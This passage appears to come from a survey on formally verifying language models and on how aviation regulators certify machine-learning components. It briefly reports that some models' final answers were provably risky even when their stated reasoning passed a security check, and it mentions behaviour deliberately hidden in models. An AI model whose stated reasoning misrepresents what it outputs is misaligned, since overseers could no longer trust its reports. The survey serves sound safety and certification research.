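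Deployed language models have limited input lengths and a fixed number of bits, so questions about them are decidable. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has 4,699 digits.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that undecidability concerns a procedure applied across programs, so a proof about one particular model may still be possible. For example, if a recurrent network's output weights are all zero and its output bias is negative, a one-line proof shows that it scores every string below ½. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their result leaves room for incomplete methods, which sometimes answer "unknown".

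In any fixed formal system, though, some true statements of the form "this network accepts nothing" have no proof. If they all had proofs, a program could decide whether a network accepts any string by searching for a proof and for an accepted string at the same time, since one search would always succeed. But that question is undecidable. A deployed model avoids this problem because a list of every case is a proof, but the list is far too long to write.

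Shorter proofs may not exist either. Feng and Stiller show that for models in general, with a limited prompt length and no random sampling, proving that a model never leaks is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, some models that never leak have no short proof of it, so AI systems that write proofs couldn't find one. Random sampling makes the problem harder, because the proof must also account for how many of the random draws leak at each prompt.

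The design of a model can make certification easier. Feng and Stiller describe a class of transformers for which certification takes a reasonable amount of time. In these models, the early layers attend only to short stretches of text, and the last layer has a single attention head that covers the whole text. With two layers that cover the whole text, certification is co-NP-complete again.

### Bounds on the probability of a response

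Wadhwa and colleagues' program, BEAVER, bounds the probability that a model's response to a single prompt passes a check, so it doesn't have to cover every prompt. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and tracks the total probability of finished responses that pass, finished responses that fail, and unfinished responses.

Suppose a prompt asks for someone's email address, and a response fails the check if it contains an address from a private list. A search through the possible responses has so far found passing ones with a total probability of 0.60 and failing ones with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.25 is unchecked, so the probability of passing is between 0.60 and 0.85. These bounds hold whenever the search stops, and they get tighter as it continues.

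They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters; the number in each model's name gives its size in billions. For each task they used 300 prompts, each combining a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. They call a prompt "safe" if the response passes with a probability of at least 90%, "risky" if the probability is lower, and "open" if the bounds don't establish either.

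| Model | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxic text (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

These are real guarantees about models of a useful size, but "safe" here permits a violation in one response out of ten. The check for toxic text is a neural network, so the proof is about what that network classifies as toxic. Responses in both tasks are at most 32 tokens long, or about two sentences.

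Longer responses are difficult because the probability is spread over too many of them. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most likely response would have a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens. BEAVER leaves anything below 0.001 unresolved in these two tasks.

The method can also check whether a model's stated reasoning predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues gave coding prompts to two models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other.

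Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, which can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. They search for harmful responses, using patterns in the model's internal activity to guide the search. The bound is valid even if this guidance is unreliable, because it is the sum of the probabilities of harmful responses the search has found.

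### Proofs that use the model's mechanism

A proof that covers every input without trying each one needs some knowledge of how the model works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs about 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and 8,320 parameters. The models' task was to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. This task is fully specified and has only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also measure the models' exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

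They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Since attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simpler sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover the sequence 5, 9, 30, 12, it is enough to check sequences that keep the maximum (30) and the last number (12) and fill the other places with all 5s, all 9s, or repeats of 30 and 12.

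| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs lower it much more, because they replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the bounds to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts the idea as a general method.

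*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The paper also argues that earlier explanations of these networks were incomplete.

The main obstacle to proving things about larger models is the way approximation errors add up. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, one important table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the product directly causes little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof established nothing useful.

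*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could, in principle, build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in terms of simpler features. As in bound propagation, the bound on the error can grow at every layer, so the guarantee can become weaker in deeper networks.

A more modest goal is to prove that an explanation describes the model. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour by itself. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require a circuit's output to stay within δ of the full network's output for every input in a region, with the rest of the network held at fixed values. They merge the circuit and the full network into one network, as in other comparisons of two networks, and check it with the verifier α,β-CROWN. When circuits were chosen by testing sample inputs,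 tiny changes to those inputs could push the two outputs more than δ apart.

Hadad and colleagues worked with standard image networks from the verification literature, not language models. Their proofs cover small changes to pictures, which have no direct equivalent in text. The proofs also show only that the circuit behaves like the network under those changes, and both may give wrong answers.

### Accepting less than a proof

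Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with the build-up of errors by replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. The idea comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They propose heuristic arguments, in which one reasons step by step, as in a proof, but assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

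Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof that uses only these bounds must allow for a total error of up to 100. If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the total will typically be no more than about 1. In a heuristic argument, we would start from that estimate and revise it if someone showed that, say, half the errors always have the same sign.

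The default assumption is that $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ unless an argument shows that $X$ and $Y$ are correlated. Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure that takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate. They listed properties it should have, found that no existing candidate had them all, and left open whether any procedure does.

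In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton later compared two ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling, using small transformers. One method searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. The other, closer in spirit to a heuristic argument, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates from it. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and the search method did best.

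A successful heuristic argument could give a reasonable estimate of the risk of a failure that no test has triggered. It would not give a limit on that risk, because quantities it treats as unrelated may be related, as when heavy rain causes both of a car's sensors to fail.

The estimate is also an average over some distribution of prompts, so it doesn't protect against a user who searches for prompts that produce harmful output. Like a proof, it needs a formal definition of harm. Cryptographic results also show limits on what any practical inspection of a model can establish about behaviour someone has deliberately hidden in it.

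## What certification bodies accept as evidence

Regulators have to decide which learned models people may use in dangerous settings, even though researchers disagree about what "verified" means. Aviation authorities have published detailed guidance on the evidence they expect. This guidance builds on their rules for ordinary software.

### How regulators approve ordinary aircraft software

An aircraft maker first works out how much harm each function could do if it failed. For large passenger aircraft, the severity of that harm determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously developers must work. The required level of rigour is called the assurance level.

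| Worst effect of a failure | Highest permitted frequency | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The limits on failure frequency apply to the function as a whole. For the software alone, regulators ask for evidence that the developers worked in a way that finds mistakes, rather than for a failure rate, because they do not trust the available ways of estimating that rate. Demonstrating even the limit for major failures with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free hours.

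Under the main software standard, DO-178C, developers write requirements, write code to meet them, and record which requirement each piece of code implements. Suppose the crew must get a warning when fuel drops below 500 kilograms. This requirement leads to a line such as `if fuel < 500 then warn`, and to tests at 499, 500 and 501 kilograms. At levels A to C, developers also measure which code the tests have run. Code that the tests never run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for.

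A supplement, DO-333, allows sound formal methods to be used for part of this work. Urban and Miné describe how several tools can be combined. Frama-C proves that individual functions meet written contracts, assuming that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Astrée, which can analyse a few million lines of code, proves that assumption. CompCert, a formally verified compiler, ensures that the machine code behaves like the source code. Without such assurance about the compiler, results about the source code do not count for the machine code.

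### The step that training breaks

Much of this still works for a learned model. The code that runs a network only does simple arithmetic, so developers can trace and test it as usual. But the model's behaviour comes from its weights. If a network learned the fuel warning from examples, nobody could point to the weights that encode "below 500 kilograms".

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies the gap in current certification as the inability to directly trace the low-level design produced by training to the function's purpose. Measuring coverage does not help. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

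Developers can still test the network at 499 and 501 kilograms, but those tests are weaker evidence than they were for the written program, whose code visibly treats all values below 500 alike. Someone would have to prove that the network does the same over that region.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". This is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, generalises and is robust. EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets out the steps.

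Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work. It consists of parameters with ranges, such as altitude or the blur that vibration causes in a camera image. Experts review the domain, and the requirements must cover detecting inputs outside it. The domain resembles the region $X$ in a formal specification, but some of its parameters, such as the weather in a picture, may be described only in words.

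The data must be complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, but twenty give $10^{20}$, and nearly all of those would be empty however much data the developers collected. EASA acknowledges that most cases need extensive expert judgement.

Representative data must be independent draws from the right distribution. Statistical guarantees depend on this assumption, and EASA treats assessing it as a prerequisite for bounds on generalisation. For simple parameters such as altitude, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. These can reveal a mismatch, but passing them does not prove that there is none.

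Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If one flight in 100,000 meets volcanic ash, a representative sample of 10,000 flights will probably contain no such flight. Developers can add real or simulated examples, but the sample then overrepresents ash, and they must correct for this before using the sample to bound the error rate.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list further objectives for the model itself. Developers must

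- give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises;
- measure its performance on independent data;
- show that it withstands small changes to its inputs and adverse conditions;
- show that converting it into the version that runs on the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour.

A formal proof could contribute to several of these, but EASA does not require one. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) list formal methods, run-time monitors and automatically generated tests among the techniques EASA was exploring as acceptable evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use.

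EASA's initial policy excludes learned models from levels A and B, and accepts only models that are trained on labelled examples and finish training before use. A model does not get a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. Developers therefore cannot assume that a verified monitor around a network will relax the requirements on the network.

### Draft rules and a joint standard

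The 2024 paper is guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. Comments were due by August 12.

EASA is also turning the guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

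SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The draft of August 2025 covers only models that do not change after supervised training, and only up to level C. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June, but warned that the schedule could change. According to the committee's presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is closer to a statistical guarantee than to a proof about every input.

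The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as a model's expected error, the confidence in its outputs, and its sensitivity to input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. D'Amour and colleagues' findings on underspecification support the FAA's position, because one training procedure may return different models, and evidence about the procedure applies equally to all of them.

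The FAA has considered evidence case by case. In an early example, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

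### Assurance cases

Such varied evidence needs an argument to connect it. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned models, builds the case in stages, from the system's safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment.

Suppose a network like the one from Collins must never recommend a cruising altitude above the aircraft's safe maximum. An assurance case might contain these claims:

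| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The specification contains the right maximum for each weight and temperature | Review by engineers |
| Within its operating conditions, the network never recommends more than that maximum | Formal proof |
| The aircraft's computer reproduces the network in the proof closely enough | Analysis of rounding, comparison of outputs |
| The weight and temperature readings are accurate enough | Sensor tests |
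| Outside the operating conditions, the system makes no recommendation | Tests of the code that checks inputs |

The proof supports only the second claim, and the argument needs all five. If the engineers had used the figures for a lighter aircraft, the proof would still be valid but the recommendation could be too high. The developers could add a sixth claim, that the pilot would notice such an error, but that claim would also need evidence. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

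*Verification of the learned model*, York's guidance on the verification stage by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, lets developers choose tests or formal methods. It states that formal verification provides "irrefutable evidence" that a model satisfies its formal properties. That claim is too strong for a deployed model, because rounding or a solver bug can invalidate the result.

Their criteria for compelling evidence are more careful. Evidence should cover all the requirements and operating conditions, state its assumptions, and concern things that matter to the system. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to weather changes more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. By this standard, a proof that a model's output stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 8/255 also needs an argument for why such changes matter on the road.

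### An international standard and a European law

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods. The properties it covers include stability (whether the output stays the same across a set of inputs) and reachability (which states a network can bring about when it acts in an environment). Part 2 leaves the user to choose the set of inputs and decide what result is good enough.

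Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It does not define robustness mathematically, set a numerical threshold or require a proof. Robustness here means being as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a backup system is one way to achieve it. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

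Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2, 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the original dates may not hold.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends aviation law so that aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response.

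### Whether computability limits what the law can require

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, argue that digital computers may be unable to satisfy some legal requirements for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and a right to explanation. In outline:

1. A trustworthy system would ideally guarantee that its answers are correct, or at least recognize when it cannot answer correctly.
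2. Such a guarantee requires a program that can compute the right answers.
3. For many tasks on continuous inputs, no such program exists.
4. So no digital system can be trustworthy in this sense on those tasks.

The third step rests on theorems like those described earlier about classes that touch. The first step is the weak one for drawing conclusions about Article 15, because the article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not a correct answer to every input. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time might comply. Boche and colleagues call their notion of trustworthiness "rather strict" and say others are easier to put into practice.

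The result also depends on the description of the task. Suppose a device must warn the crew whenever the aircraft is below 1,000 feet. No program can always do this correctly if the task is defined by the true altitude, but if it is defined by a reading in whole feet, one comparison is enough. Rounding may change the right answer near the limit, but engineers can allow for this with a safety margin, such as starting the warning at 1,010 feet. The argument would be a serious objection to a law that required provably correct answers in every physical situation, but Article 15 does not require them.

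### Which meanings these bodies have adopted

| Body or document | What the evidence is mainly about | Closest meaning of "verified" |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Data, training, the model and its deployment | Statistical bounds and robustness |
| Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | The development process | Statistical performance above a threshold |
| FAA | The deployed model | Statistical bounds and limited sensitivity to input changes |
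| York's guidance | A safety claim about the system | A system guarantee that rests on an argument, with or without proofs |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A trained network | Properties over a region, especially robustness |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The system throughout its lifecycle | Declared accuracy and general resilience |

None of these certification bodies has adopted Crook and colleagues' model-independent definitions. However, in its policy on AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification (formal approval) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. On that principle, a company could use an unapproved AI system to write a proof about its software, as long as the company had good evidence that the proof checker was reliable.
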